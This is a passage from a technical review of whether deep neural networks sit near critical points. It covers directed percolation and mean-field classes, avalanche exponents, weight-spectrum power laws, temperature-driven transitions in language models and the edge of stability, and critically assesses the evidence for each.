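The constants γ and κ are metric factors, and the collapse requires knowing them for each network. *Scaling behavior of the directed percolation universality class* describes the same requirement for lattice models, which share one curve only after each is rescaled by its own factors. These factors can differ widely within a class. In *Connecting the Micro-dynamics to the Emergent Macro-variables* (2011), the factor that multiplies the distance from the critical point ranges from 0.211 to 1.741 across four lattice models. *Universal scaling behavior of directed percolation around the upper critical dimension* explains that the metric factors contain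 everything specific to a model, such as the lattice structure and the range of the interactions.

Tamai and colleagues derived formulas for both constants in infinitely wide networks. At a bias deviation of 0.3, κ is 0.233 for tanh and 0.253 for erf, a similar function. κ also varies along the boundary of a single activation function, whereas the exponents do not. The universality class therefore does not determine the product κ*L*, which helps determine whether a network of depth *L* generalizes.

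Finite width adds a third constant, μ. Tamai and colleagues ran tanh networks with 50 to 400 units per layer at the infinite-width critical point, averaging over 10,000 runs. When they multiplied ε by the width *N* and plotted it against *l*/*N*, the results for different widths fell on a single curve. To describe this, they added a loss of (μ/*N*)ε per layer to the equation. They could not calculate μ, but fitting it to the simulations gave 0.66. At this value, the extra loss reduces ε by a factor of e over 76 layers in a network of width 50 and over about 600 layers at width 400. They conclude that the width should be at least μ*L* for the infinite-width theory to hold reasonably well. Caesar points out that μ describes the average over many networks, and that ε falls faster in a typical one.

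### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so each unit receives signals only from its neighbourhood. Two signals can therefore agree in one part of the image and differ in another. Each layer also has several channels, which apply different filters in parallel.

With infinitely many channels, the mean-field exponents still hold. At the critical point, a change to one pixel spreads by diffusion, over a distance proportional to the square root of the depth. The diffusion constant is another metric factor, which Tamai and colleagues do not calculate. They argue that with few channels, random fluctuations proportional to √ε become important and move the network into the directed percolation class.

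| Class | β | Exponent of the correlation depth | Fall in ε at the critical point for ten times the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 1 | 1 | 10 times |
| Directed percolation, two-dimensional images | 0.58 | 1.29 | 2.8 times |
| Directed percolation, one-dimensional inputs | 0.276 | 1.734 | 1.4 times |

Tamai and colleagues ran a million simulations of one-dimensional networks with 400 positions and 10 channels, and 4,000 simulations of two-dimensional networks with 100 by 100 positions and 5 channels. When rescaled with the directed percolation exponents, the curves for different weight variances collapsed onto one another reasonably well, though in one dimension they remained visibly tilted. Tamai and colleagues suggest the tilt arises because two signals almost never become exactly identical, which acts like a small disturbance near the critical point.

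This is evidence because the exponents came from earlier work on directed percolation, and the simulation results could have failed to match them. But the evidence is weakened because Tamai and colleagues chose the critical weight deviations, 1.408 and 1.404, to produce the collapse. The test would have been stricter if they had measured the critical point independently or made a comparison with the exponents of a competing class.

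The square-root noise is also doubtful for very small differences. A layer acts on these almost linearly, so if the difference between two signals is halved everywhere, the difference in the next layer is halved too, including its random fluctuations. The noise in ε is then proportional to ε itself, as Caesar finds in fully connected networks. The directed percolation scaling may therefore hold only over a limited range of depths.

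If it holds, it changes how depth trades off against width. In a fully connected network the relevant ratio is *L*/*N*, so doubling the width allows twice the depth. In a one-dimensional convolutional network with *n* positions, the ratio would be *L*/*n*^1.58, so doubling the number of positions would allow three times the depth.

### Avalanches of signal strength

A single signal can also have an absorbing state. In a tanh network without biases, a signal that reaches zero stays at zero. Biases remove this state because they produce a new signal in every layer. They do not separate two identical signals, however, since both receive the same biases. The transition in signal strength is therefore sharp only at the point *W* = 1 with zero biases, while the order–chaos transition occurs along a line.

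Ghavasieh and colleagues studied this point using avalanches, which are bursts of activity. Physicists use the term for systems such as earthquakes and magnets, and neuroscientists use it for brains. Here the threshold is the signal's strength at the input. An avalanche lasts as long as the signal stays above the threshold, so its duration is a number of layers. Its size is the signal's excess over the threshold, summed over those layers.

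The networks had 3,000 layers, between 25 and 1,000 units per layer, and no biases. For each width, Ghavasieh and colleagues collected about four million avalanches, drawing new weights after every 5,000 inputs. Avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude, and durations over more than two. Extrapolated to infinite width, the exponents were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration. These are close to the exponents measured for Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet whose magnetization changes in small jumps. In one experiment, those were 1.33 ± 0.05 for size and 1.50 ± 0.07 for duration.

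A third exponent describes how average avalanche size grows with duration. If this growth follows a power law, the exponent must equal (duration exponent − 1) / (size exponent − 1). The fitted exponents at width 1,000 give 1.59. Ghavasieh and colleagues measured 1.53 directly from sizes and durations, and 1.58 ± 0.11 by rescaling the average profiles of avalanches of different durations until they overlapped. These estimates are precise enough to exclude 2, but not to distinguish 1.5 from 1.6.

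Ghavasieh and colleagues searched for the weight variance that made the power-law plots straightest, so the straightness of the plots is weaker evidence than the exponents. The corrections to the variance that they found, from 0.03 at width 25 to 0.001 at width 1,000, are of the same order as 1/*N*, which Caesar gives as the increase in weight variance that keeps the size of a typical signal constant in a linear network.

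The inputs were weak enough that the network was approximately linear. At width 1,000, a typical pre-activation starts at about 0.003, where tanh differs from a straight line by a few parts per million. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a random factor, so the logarithm of the signal follows a random walk. An avalanche lasts as long as this walk stays above its starting point. Walks without drift have avalanche exponents of 4/3 and 3/2, with or without nonlinear units. The measured exponents therefore confirm that the scan removed the drift, but they contain little information about the activation function beyond its slope at zero.

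### The four-parameter theory

Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, derives the exponents from the activation function. The starting point is the recursion for the signal variance *q* at finite width, where the central limit theorem gives the size of the random fluctuations in each layer. The next step is to expand the square of the activation function for small inputs,

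φ(*x*)² ≈ *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴.

Inserting this into the recursion gives the change in *q* from one layer to the next:

Δ*q* = *h* + *rq* − *aq*² + √(2*D*₁*q* + 2*D*₂*q*²) η,

where η is a standard normal random number. The drive *h* = *Wa*₀ + *B* produces a signal even if none arrives from the layer before. The growth rate *r* = *Wa*₂ − 1 is zero at the infinite-width critical point, and *a* = −3*Wa*₄ limits large signals. The last two parameters set the noise: *D*₁ = *W*²*a*₁²/(2*N*) and *D*₂ = *W*²(6*a*₁*a*₃ + 2*a*₂²)/(2*N*). The theory's four parameters are *r*, *h*, *D*₁ and *D*₂.

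The avalanches differ depending on whether the *D*₁ term dominates or is zero. If it dominates, the noise is proportional to √*q*, as in directed percolation, and 2√*q* follows a random walk with a pull towards zero that strengthens as the walk approaches zero. If *D*₁ is zero, the noise is proportional to *q*, and the logarithm of *q* follows a random walk without this pull. Its drift is *r* − *D*₂ per layer, which vanishes at a weight variance slightly above the infinite-width critical value.

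| Property of the avalanches | Noise proportional to √*q* | Noise proportional to *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Size exponent | 3/2 | 4/3 |
| Duration exponent | 2 | 3/2 |
| Exponent of average size against duration | 2 | 3/2 |
| Share that lasts more than ten times as long | 10 times smaller | 3.2 times smaller |

For tanh, the expansion is tanh² *x* ≈ *x*² − (2/3)*x*⁴. It has no linear term, so *a*₁ and *D*₁ are zero, and the theory gives the exponents in the right-hand column. These agree with the ones Ghavasieh and colleagues had measured.

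The evidence for the left-hand column comes from a simulation. Ghavasieh chose coefficients that would place one function in each class, then simulated the recursion for *q* for 200 million steps with *N* = 1,000. Both sets of exponents matched the predictions. But the expansion prescribed for the first function, φ² = 10⁻²⁰ + 0.001*x* + *x*² − *x*⁴/2, is negative at *x* = −0.0005. The square of a real function can't be negative, so no real activation function has this expansion over the whole range. Even with these coefficients, the *D*₁ noise exceeds the *D*₂ noise only while *q* is below 5 × 10⁻⁷.

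Ordinary activation functions seem unable to reach the first class. The coefficient *a*₁ equals 2φ(0)φ′(0), so it is zero for every smooth function that passes through the origin. Giving φ(0) a small non-zero value creates some *D*₁ noise, but also a drive. By the formulas above, *h* is about *N*/2 times as large as *D*₁ near the critical point for a function without extreme curvature. The exponents 3/2, 2 and 2 require a drive much smaller than *D*₁. Di Santo and colleagues show that even a weak drive continuously lowers the size and duration exponents, because separate avalanches merge. Ghavasieh notes that the random-walk values return at *h* = *D*₁/2. The simulations thus support the mathematics of the two classes, but not the claim that designers can choose between them with usable activation functions.

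### Avalanches in residual networks

Exponents close to those in the left-hand column did appear in a different architecture. Ghavasieh and colleagues recorded a million avalanches in each of three untrained ResNets, which are convolutional image classifiers with residual connections. They counted every operation as a layer, which gave depths of 60, 158 and 464. Normalization changes the signal strength abruptly between operations, so they replaced the constant threshold with four that vary by layer: the layer's average signal strength, and that average plus one, two or three standard deviations. Average avalanche size grew roughly as the square of duration for all four thresholds, and the size and duration exponents were consistent with this. They assign the ResNets to the mean-field directed percolation class.

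The power laws were less clear than in the tanh networks, and the largest avalanches departed from them. With 60 layers, durations also span less than a factor of 100. The exponents don't identify a single class, because Di Santo and colleagues show that directed percolation and at least three other classes of absorbing transition share the mean-field values 3/2, 2 and 2. The four-parameter theory doesn't explain the result, because it describes fully connected networks without normalization or residual connections.

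### Maximal susceptibility and trainability

Ghavasieh and colleagues also use the signal-strength transition to explain why networks train poorly along most of the order–chaos boundary. They define a susceptibility as the change in the steady signal strength, √*Q*, for a small change in the weight variance. Without biases, their mean-field formula gives 3.5 at *W* = 1.01 and 35 at *W* = 1.0001, and it diverges at *W* = 1. Biases smooth the transition, as an external field does in a magnet, so the susceptibility has a finite peak that falls as the bias variance grows.

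The positions of these peaks form a line in the plane of weight and bias variances. Ghavasieh and colleagues call it Widom-like, after the line of maximal response that continues beyond a fluid's critical point. The Widom-like line meets the order–chaos boundary only at *W* = 1 with zero biases. The correlation depth for two inputs is infinite all along the boundary, whereas the response of a single signal is large only on the part of the Widom-like line where biases are small.

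They compared the lines with the training results for their 300-layer tanh networks. After ten passes through a subset of MNIST, training accuracy was high in a region that began near the susceptibility peak. The region narrowed as the bias variance grew, and the networks no longer trained once it reached about 0.006. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10. The position of the peak correlated with the start of the trainable region at 0.98 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. The logarithm of the peak's height correlated less strongly with the region's width, at 0.83 and 0.58 respectively.

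The first pair of correlations is weaker evidence than it seems, because both positions move steadily towards larger weight variances as the biases grow. The order–chaos boundary does too, but Ghavasieh and colleagues don't give a corresponding correlation for it. The disappearance of the trainable region is better evidence, since the boundary continues past that point and the correlation depth alone can't explain the failure. But the loss of similarity information measured by κ*L* also worsens as the biases grow, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It used a single learning rate and measured accuracy only on the training data.

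Real inputs also keep a network away from the exact critical point. Raising the input strength from 0.1 to 1.7 lowered the susceptibility peak and raised the weight variance at which the power laws were clearest from about 1.005 to 1.05. Since engineers usually rescale data to a strength of about 1, Ghavasieh and colleagues describe trainable networks as quasi-critical, meaning near a critical point but not at it.

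In the ResNets, they varied the scale factor that normalization applies to each signal. The susceptibility peaked near a factor of 1. Earlier training experiments by other researchers found good performance between about 0.1 and 1, and worse performance above 1 or below 0.05. The peak is at one edge of the trainable range, as it is in the tanh networks.

### Several classes under different names

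Untrained networks fall into more than one universality class. The exponents depend on the activation function, on whether the layers are fully connected or convolutional, and on which quantity the researcher tracks across layers. The class names are also inconsistent, because a class can refer to the difference between two signals, to avalanches of one signal, or to its average variance.

*Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (Lesser and Chowdhury, 2026) uses the last of these, sorting activation functions by where the variance settles, whether it is stable there, and how fast it approaches that value.

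| Source | Quantity | Classes | Class of a fully connected tanh network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamai and colleagues | Difference between two signals | Mean-field, directed percolation | Mean-field |
| Ghavasieh and colleagues | Avalanches of one signal | Barkhausen noise, mean-field directed percolation | Barkhausen noise |
| Ghavasieh | Avalanches of one signal | Directed-percolation-like, random-walk-like | Random-walk-like |
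| Lesser and Chowdhury | Average variance of one signal | Scale-invariant, half-stable, stable | Stable |

The four names in the last column are compatible and describe one kind of network. In the stable class, which includes tanh, the variance at the critical point slowly falls to zero. In the half-stable class, a small variance grows until it reaches a non-zero value. Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU defined as *x*/(1 + e^(−*x*)), belongs to this class. ReLU is scale-invariant because its critical variance stays constant at any size.

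Lesser and Chowdhury moved between these classes by assigning tanh to a random share of the units and Swish to the rest. Tanh tends to shrink the variance and Swish tends to inflate it. At a critical share of tanh units, these effects cancel and the variance no longer depends on depth, even though every unit is smooth. For very small signals, expanding both functions gives a critical share of 3/35, or about 9%. In training runs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, test performance was best near the predicted share.

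## Whether trained networks operate near a critical point

The transitions described so far occur in networks with random weights. A stronger claim is that networks that perform well end up near a critical point, either because training moves their weights towards criticality or because engineers have unknowingly selected for it by keeping the designs that worked. The second explanation could be true even if training moves every individual network away from the critical point, as long as newer designs end up closer to it than older ones did. Researchers have looked for signs of criticality in the activity, weights and generated text of trained networks.

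### Activity in trained image classifiers

The broadest survey of activity is by Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*. They took 80 image classifiers from a public library, Torchvision, all trained on the 1.28 million photographs of the ImageNet-1k dataset, and measured two quantities in each. The branching ratio σ is the average activity of the output layer divided by that of the input layer. The second quantity is the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent,

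λ₀ = (1/*L*) ln Λ₀,

where *L* is the number of layers and Λ₀ is the factor by which the network amplifies the small input change to which it is most sensitive. In this scheme, a critical network has σ = 1 and λ₀ = 0, a subcritical one has lower values, and a supercritical one has higher values.

All 80 classifiers were supercritical, but the newer ones were less so. The distance |1 − σ| and λ₀ both fell by more than a factor of ten over about a decade, and their rank correlations with time were −0.37 and −0.46. Networks closer to the critical values also classified more accurately. In regressions that allowed for differences between architecture families, the two dynamical measures explained 32 to 50% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 7 to 20% for the numbers of modules and parameters.

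This trend is the main evidence that selection favours criticality, but λ₀ is a flawed measure of distance from criticality. It includes a division by depth, so it falls in deeper networks even if the total amplification stays the same. With Λ₀ = 100, λ₀ is 0.23 for 20 layers and 0.023 for 200, although both networks amplify the most sensitive input change a hundredfold. To check for this, Vock and Meisel used Λ₀ alone and found that it still correlated with accuracy.

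All three measures also depend on the scale of a network's outputs. Halving every weight and bias in a classifier's last layer halves σ and Λ₀ but leaves all its decisions unchanged, because the same class still has the largest output. Networks can therefore differ in apparent distance from criticality without differing in accuracy. This complicates the study's comparison of original Torchvision weights with later weights for the same architectures. The later weights raised accuracy by a median of 2.81 percentage points and usually lowered both |1 − σ| and Λ₀. But the newer training recipe includes label smoothing, which discourages very large outputs, so it could have improved accuracy and lowered the dynamical measures independently.

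The condition λ₀ = 0 also differs from the order–chaos boundary, which concerns typical perturbations instead of the most amplified one. In a very wide linear network with nine square layers of random weights at *W* = 1, a typical perturbation keeps its size, but random-matrix theory gives an amplification of about 5.1 for the most sensitive direction, so λ₀ is 0.18. The two conditions agree only as the network becomes very deep.

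Vock and Meisel varied network size only in untrained tanh networks of 1,000 layers. The critical weight scale fell as the width *N* grew, with a fitted exponent of −0.545. Mean-field theory alone predicts −1/2, because the variance of each weight at the critical point is proportional to 1/*N*. For trained networks, the study has no series of sizes to which finite-size scaling could be applied.

### Controlling the exponent during training

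Interventions are more informative than correlations between different models. Vock and Meisel trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, adding a loss penalty proportional to (λ₀ − λₜ)², the squared difference between the network's exponent and a target. Ordinary training left the network supercritical from all four initializations, while the penalty kept the exponent near its target and improved test accuracy. They tried targets of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and accuracy was highest with a target of 0 and a moderate penalty.

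They also applied the penalty to continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and often becomes worse at learning new ones. Over 2,000 two-class ImageNet tasks, λ₀ rose as accuracy fell. An existing remedy, which resets little-used units, kept λ₀ lower and preserved accuracy. The penalty did equally well. Results from both methods fell on one curve when accuracy was plotted against λ₀, which is the study's best evidence that the exponent matters. It doesn't show that a critical point is responsible, because a penalty that prevents excessive sensitivity to the input could help for other reasons.

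Another experiment is harder to interpret. Vock and Meisel studied model collapse, in which a model degrades because each generation trains on the previous generation's output. They trained an image-generating network over 40 generations. Its exponents reached zero around generations 15 to 25, then turned negative as its images lost all variation. A classifier tested on the final images was 94.7% accurate with the penalty and 10% accurate, which is chance level, without it. But a network that produces the same image for every input is insensitive to its input, so its exponent must be negative. Collapse and subcriticality are therefore the same event here, and a penalty on negative exponents directly penalizes collapse.

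A later experiment found the opposite relationship between criticality and accuracy. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, gave each unit a local rule that strengthened some of its incoming weights if its output varied too little between images and weakened them if it varied too much. Without any task to learn, networks of nine hidden layers converged to σ = 1 and λ₀ = 0 from above and below. Training on MNIST with gradient descent drove the networks further into the supercritical regime. Combining gradient descent with the local rule kept λ₀ near zero, but accuracy fell as the rule acted more strongly and was highest with gradient descent alone.

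The local rule contains no information about the task, and its weight changes tended to oppose those of gradient descent. This could explain the lost accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that a critical network must perform worse. The results still count against the first version of the claim, because ordinary training moved networks away from the critical point in this study and left them supercritical in the earlier one.

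### Recurrent networks and language models

Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, got different results with another architecture, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one token at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. They trained networks with 8 to 128 hidden units to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 28 random seeds for each size. They counted a unit as active if its value was far enough from its average, and defined an avalanche as an unbroken run of steps that each had at least one active unit.

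Around the point in training when test loss was lowest, avalanche sizes in the smallest networks followed a power law with a cutoff. The branching parameter, the average number of units that each active unit activates at the next step, rose during training to about 0.9. At that value, a disturbance shrinks by a factor of e in 9.5 steps, whereas the reviews were 500 tokens long. In larger networks, the branching parameter stayed further below 1 and avalanche sizes generally did not follow a power law. Most networks of all sizes still reached about 87% test accuracy, so criticality was not needed for good performance on this task.

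The dependence on size is also unusual, because signs of a real transition should become clearer in larger systems. The fitted exponent changed substantially with the activity threshold, but in a critical branching process it is 3/2 regardless of the threshold. Ren and Feng therefore call the behaviour critical-like and dependent on capacity.

In transformers, a Lyapunov exponent near zero may come from the architecture. *Chaos in reason* (2026) cites work by Tomihari and colleagues in which normalization layers limit instability and push the largest exponent towards zero. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured how two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, stretched perturbations at checkpoints saved during training. After an early phase in which some layers contracted perturbations more strongly, individual layers became more sensitive. But the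 directions that one layer stretched lined up less and less with those the next stretched, so the model as a whole stretched perturbations only moderately. The model's average exponent settled early in training, while the exponents of single layers kept changing. A stable overall exponent can therefore hide considerable reorganization inside a network, which limits the exponent's use for interpretability.

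Ghavasieh and colleagues measured avalanches in untrained networks, and they don't expect trained networks in general to stay near criticality. A task introduces characteristic scales, which a critical system lacks. For instance, a digit classifier must respond strongly to the small stroke that turns a 3 into an 8 and ignore much larger changes in the thickness of the line. They suggest looking instead for critical subspaces, meaning combinations of units whose joint activity is critical while the rest of the network is not.

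The idea that criticality may be confined to a subspace comes from neuroscience. In *Low-dimensional Criticality Embedded in High-dimensional Awake Brain Dynamics*, Fontenele, Sooter and colleagues (2024) found a subspace with critical dynamics in recordings from awake animals. These dynamics were visible only at long timescales, and in many other dimensions the neurons fired largely out of step. *Is critical brain dynamics more prevalent than previously thought?* uses a model to show that averaging over a whole population can miss this kind of criticality. A search for critical subspaces in artificial networks would need strict controls, because a wide layer has so many subspaces that an investigator who tries enough of them will probably find one with a convincing power law. A subspace chosen on one set of inputs would have to pass the same tests on new inputs, and the same search would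 have to find no such subspace in a shuffled or untrained network.

### Heavy-tailed weight spectra

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney look for signs of criticality in the weights alone, which requires no data. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they took the weight matrix of each layer, multiplied it by its own transpose and computed the eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different directions. For a large square matrix of independent random weights with variance 1/*N*, the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 4. In many trained layers, a few are much larger, and above some threshold their density roughly follows a power law,

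ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α).

Here λ is an eigenvalue, unrelated to the Lyapunov exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The share of tail eigenvalues that exceed ten times the threshold is one in a thousand when α is 4 and one in ten when α is 2. Martin and Mahoney interpret a heavy tail as a sign that training has built correlations into the layer at many scales, as in a system near a critical point. They find α between about 2 and 6 in most layers of well-trained models.

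The value α = 2 is special because a power-law tail with no upper limit has a finite average eigenvalue when α is above 2 and an infinite one when α is 2 or less. In *SETOL* (2025), Martin and Christopher Hinrichs propose that α = 2 marks ideal learning in a layer, and that smaller values indicate overfitting. They connect this to renormalization through the condition that the tail eigenvalues should multiply to 1 if the tail captures what the layer has learned. The theory is semi-empirical because it takes the measured spectrum as an input instead of deriving it from the data and the training procedure.

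The exponents do contain information about model quality. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data* (2021), Martin, Peng and Mahoney analyzed hundreds of published vision and language models. Measures of the overall size of the weights tracked test accuracy well among good models, but only measures based on the power law could separate well-trained models from poorly trained ones. However, when Martin and Mahoney later analyzed models from a public contest, they found that the shape of the tail predicted accuracy among networks of equal depth but could do poorly across networks of different depths. The scale of the weights showed the reverse pattern. An exponent may therefore rank variants of one architecture correctly but fail to rank different architectures.

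This predictive success is weak evidence for criticality. A universality class fixes its exponents, but α differs between layers of a single network. The fits also cover a short range, over which a power law is hard to distinguish from other skewed distributions. If 100 eigenvalues lie in a tail with α = 4, the largest is typically only about five times the threshold.

Heavy tails also have simpler explanations that don't require the network to be at a critical point. Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues produced them in two-layer networks early in training by taking large optimization steps (*Crafting Heavy-Tails in Weight Matrix Spectrum without Gradient Noise*, 2024). Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney derived power-law tails from a family of random matrices in which correlations in the data, the effective temperature of training and the arrangement of the eigenvectors all contribute (*Models of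 Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, 2025).

Heavy tails could weaken the case for precise tuning. *Criticality and Anomalous Diffusion Underlying Dynamical and Computational Properties of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, uses random-matrix theory with heavy-tailed weights to derive an extended regime between order and chaos in which signals propagate well, so a network in this regime would not have to be tuned to one exact point. But this result relies on a heavy-tailed distribution of individual weights, and a matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without one.

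### Temperature and generated text

A language model generates text by assigning a score *z* to every possible next token and drawing one with probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where the user sets the sampling temperature *T*. A token that scores 2 points above another is 7.4 times as likely at *T* = 1, 55 times as likely at *T* = 0.5 and 2.7 times as likely at *T* = 2. Low temperatures tend to produce repetition, and high ones produce nonsense.

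Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Critical Phase Transition in Large Language Models*, tested whether a phase transition separates the text a model generates at low and high sampling temperatures. They generated text with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replaced each word with its part of speech, and measured the correlation between the parts of speech at two positions. At high temperatures, the correlation decayed quickly with distance. At low temperatures, it persisted across the text because the model repeated itself. Near *T* = 1, it decayed as a power law, as it does in human-written text. They concluded that the change is a phase transition with a critical temperature near 1.

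Strictly speaking, GPT-2 cannot have a phase transition at a positive temperature. Its probabilities for the next token depend on at most the previous 1,024 tokens. The number of possible contexts is enormous but finite, and at any positive temperature, every token has some chance of coming next. In such a process, correlations always decay exponentially at large enough distances, and long-run averages change smoothly with temperature. A strict transition could exist only in the limit of an infinitely long context, so finite-size scaling would have to use models with different context lengths as well as texts of different lengths.

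The location of the reported transition could also be explained without a critical point. At *T* = 1, the model samples from the distribution that training fitted to human text, so a good model should reproduce the power-law correlations of its training data. In *Critical Behavior in Physics and Probabilistic Formal Languages* (2017), Henry Lin and Max Tegmark showed that grammars that build sentences as branching trees can produce such correlations. Suppose that every branch splits in two and that each step along the tree halves the correlation. Doubling the distance between two words adds one step up the tree and one step down, so the correlation falls to a quarter. This gives a power law with exponent −2 without tuning a temperature. Training models on text without long-range correlations would test this explanation. If *T* = 1 is special only because models reproduce their training data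 there, correlations in the output of these models should fade quickly at *T* = 1.

Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, rewrite the transformer as an O(*N*) model, with tokens in the role of spins. Each spin in such a model is an arrow with *N* components instead of a choice between up and down. They report one transition in the sampling temperature, which they use to estimate the model's internal dimension, and another in the number of parameters, which they associate with new capabilities. The correspondence is imperfect because spins influence each other equally in both directions, whereas in a text generator later tokens depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. A chain of spins with only short-range interactions has no ordered phase at any positive temperature, so the argument depends on attention between distant tokens.

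Later work has broadened the search but has not confirmed a critical point in a trained model. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Holtorf and colleagues, 2024) measures how quickly a model's output distribution changes as a parameter varies. This method doesn't require choosing an order parameter in advance, but a peak in the rate of change could come from a crossover instead of a phase transition. *First numerical observation of the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition in language models* (Toji, Takahashi and colleagues, 2024) constructs a simple probabilistic grammar with a sharp transition in the limit of infinitely long sentences. On one side of the transition, power-law correlations occur throughout a phase instead of at a single point. If natural language resembles this grammar, its power laws would not require parameters to be tuned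 to a critical point.

### Power laws without criticality

The most general objection is that power laws can appear in systems that aren't near a critical point. Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta's *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (2014) gives a simple mechanism that explains one such law, Zipf's law, in which a pattern's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. For example, the tenth most common pattern is about a tenth as frequent as the most common one. Physicists had found Zipf's law in recordings of many neurons and interpreted it as a sign of criticality.

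Suppose that 10 units switch on independently with the same probability *p*, and that *p* itself varies from one observation to the next, taking every value between 0 and 1 equally often. An observer who doesn't know *p* sees a pattern with *k* active units with probability

P = 1 / (11 · C(10, *k*)),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of patterns with *k* active units. Rare patterns are rare in exact proportion to how many others like them exist, and this produces Zipf's law approximately. The 22nd most common pattern has a probability of 0.0091 and the 112th has 0.0020, so the rank is 5.1 times as large and the probability 4.5 times as small. As the number of units grows, the agreement improves, and a quantity that corresponds to a magnet's heat capacity per spin grows without limit. Yet the units never interact. They only respond to a shared hidden variable, which has to vary over a wide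 enough range.

In a trained network, the input is a hidden variable. A bright image or an unusual topic can change the activity of thousands of units at once, so broad statistics across inputs may reflect the dataset more than the network. One control is to hold the input fixed and vary something else. Another is to shuffle each unit's responses among inputs of the same kind, which keeps the input's shared influence but removes the effects of any remaining interactions between units. If the power law remains after shuffling, those interactions are not needed to explain it.

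Neuroscientists have debated for two decades whether brains operate near a critical point. In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported that avalanches of neural activity in slices of rat cortex had the size exponent of a critical branching process, 3/2. This supported the critical-brain hypothesis, which holds that brains operate near a phase transition because doing so helps them process information. *Large Language Models and the Critical Brain Hypothesis* argues that modern language models resemble brains as this hypothesis describes them.

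In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2017), Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe simulated networks that fired irregularly and were not critical, yet still found power-law avalanches. The power laws remained when they replaced the neurons with independent random processes that had matching statistics. Power-law avalanches therefore can't establish that a network is critical.

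Defenders of the hypothesis reply that stricter tests exist. The exponents for avalanche size, duration and average size at a given duration must satisfy the relation described earlier, and the average profiles of short and long avalanches must have the same shape after rescaling. According to Nautilus' *Do Brains Operate at a Tipping Point?*, Destexhe himself proposed the exponent relation as a test. When a Brazilian team found that recordings from several kinds of animals satisfied it, Beggs told Nautilus the result was a "smoking gun". Destexhe called its universality "astonishing" but doubted the interpretation. Avalanches scale similarly in alert and deeply anaesthetized brains, so the scaling may have nothing to do with how the brain processes information.

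The exponent relation follows from arithmetic in any system, critical or not, where avalanche size and duration both have power-law distributions and size is closely tied to duration, growing as *D*^γ. In such a system, the avalanches that last longer than *D* are roughly the ones larger than *D*^γ. Their share is proportional to *D*^(−(τ_d − 1)) when counted by duration and to *D*^(−γ(τ_s − 1)) when counted by size, where τ_d and τ_s are the exponents of the duration and size distributions. The two powers of *D* must match, so γ = (τ_d − 1)/(τ_s − 1). If measured exponents violate this relation, the power laws may be false or the fits inconsistent.

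Shape collapse adds information about how avalanches unfold, but a single random walk without drift passes this test too, since the average shape of its excursions is half an ellipse at every duration. Touboul and Destexhe's independent processes also reproduced universal scaling functions. Finite-size scaling would be more convincing evidence. It is difficult in a brain but feasible in artificial networks, where researchers can train many copies at different widths.

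*Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems* argues that strong input probably erases the signs of criticality, because external events replace the system's own dynamics. Most of the evidence it reviews comes from tissue slices, cell cultures and anaesthetized animals, all of which receive little input. *Spontaneous cortical activity is transiently poised close to criticality* found that the visual cortex came closer to criticality when animals had their eyes closed for long periods and were probably drowsy. Everything an image classifier does is a response to its input, so this evidence gives little reason to expect that a working classifier is critical.

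### The edge of stability

A different threshold in neural networks has a similar name and really does attract ordinary training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) described it in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. It concerns the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights change. For a single weight *w* with loss *aw*²/2, the curvature is *a*, and a gradient step with learning rate η gives

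*w* → (1 − η*a*)*w*.

If the curvature *a* is below 2/η, the weight *w* approaches the minimum at zero. Above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the one before. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies *w* by −0.9, so *w* changes sign and shrinks. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and its magnitude grows about tenfold in 24 steps.

Cohen and colleagues trained networks using all of the data at every step and tracked the largest curvature of the loss. It usually rose to 2/η and then hovered just above it, while the loss kept falling over longer periods, though unevenly. In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explain why training doesn't diverge. As the weights oscillate more widely along the direction of largest curvature, the cubic term in the expansion of the loss pushes them towards a region of lower curvature. The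 oscillation then dies down, and the curvature can rise again.

This feedback resembles self-organized criticality, in which a system drives itself to a critical point, but the threshold requires no collective behaviour. It exists even for a single weight, as the example shows, and halving the learning rate doubles it. The edge of stability concerns how the weights change during training, whereas the order–chaos boundary concerns how a signal changes from layer to layer while the weights are fixed, and the temperature transition concerns how text changes from token to token. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* therefore treats depth, training and generation as three separate clocks. A network at the edge of stability can be ordered or chaotic with respect to its inputs, and a curvature of 2/η alone does not show that correlations diverge or that the network belongs to a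 universality class.

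## Grokking as a test of phase transitions in training

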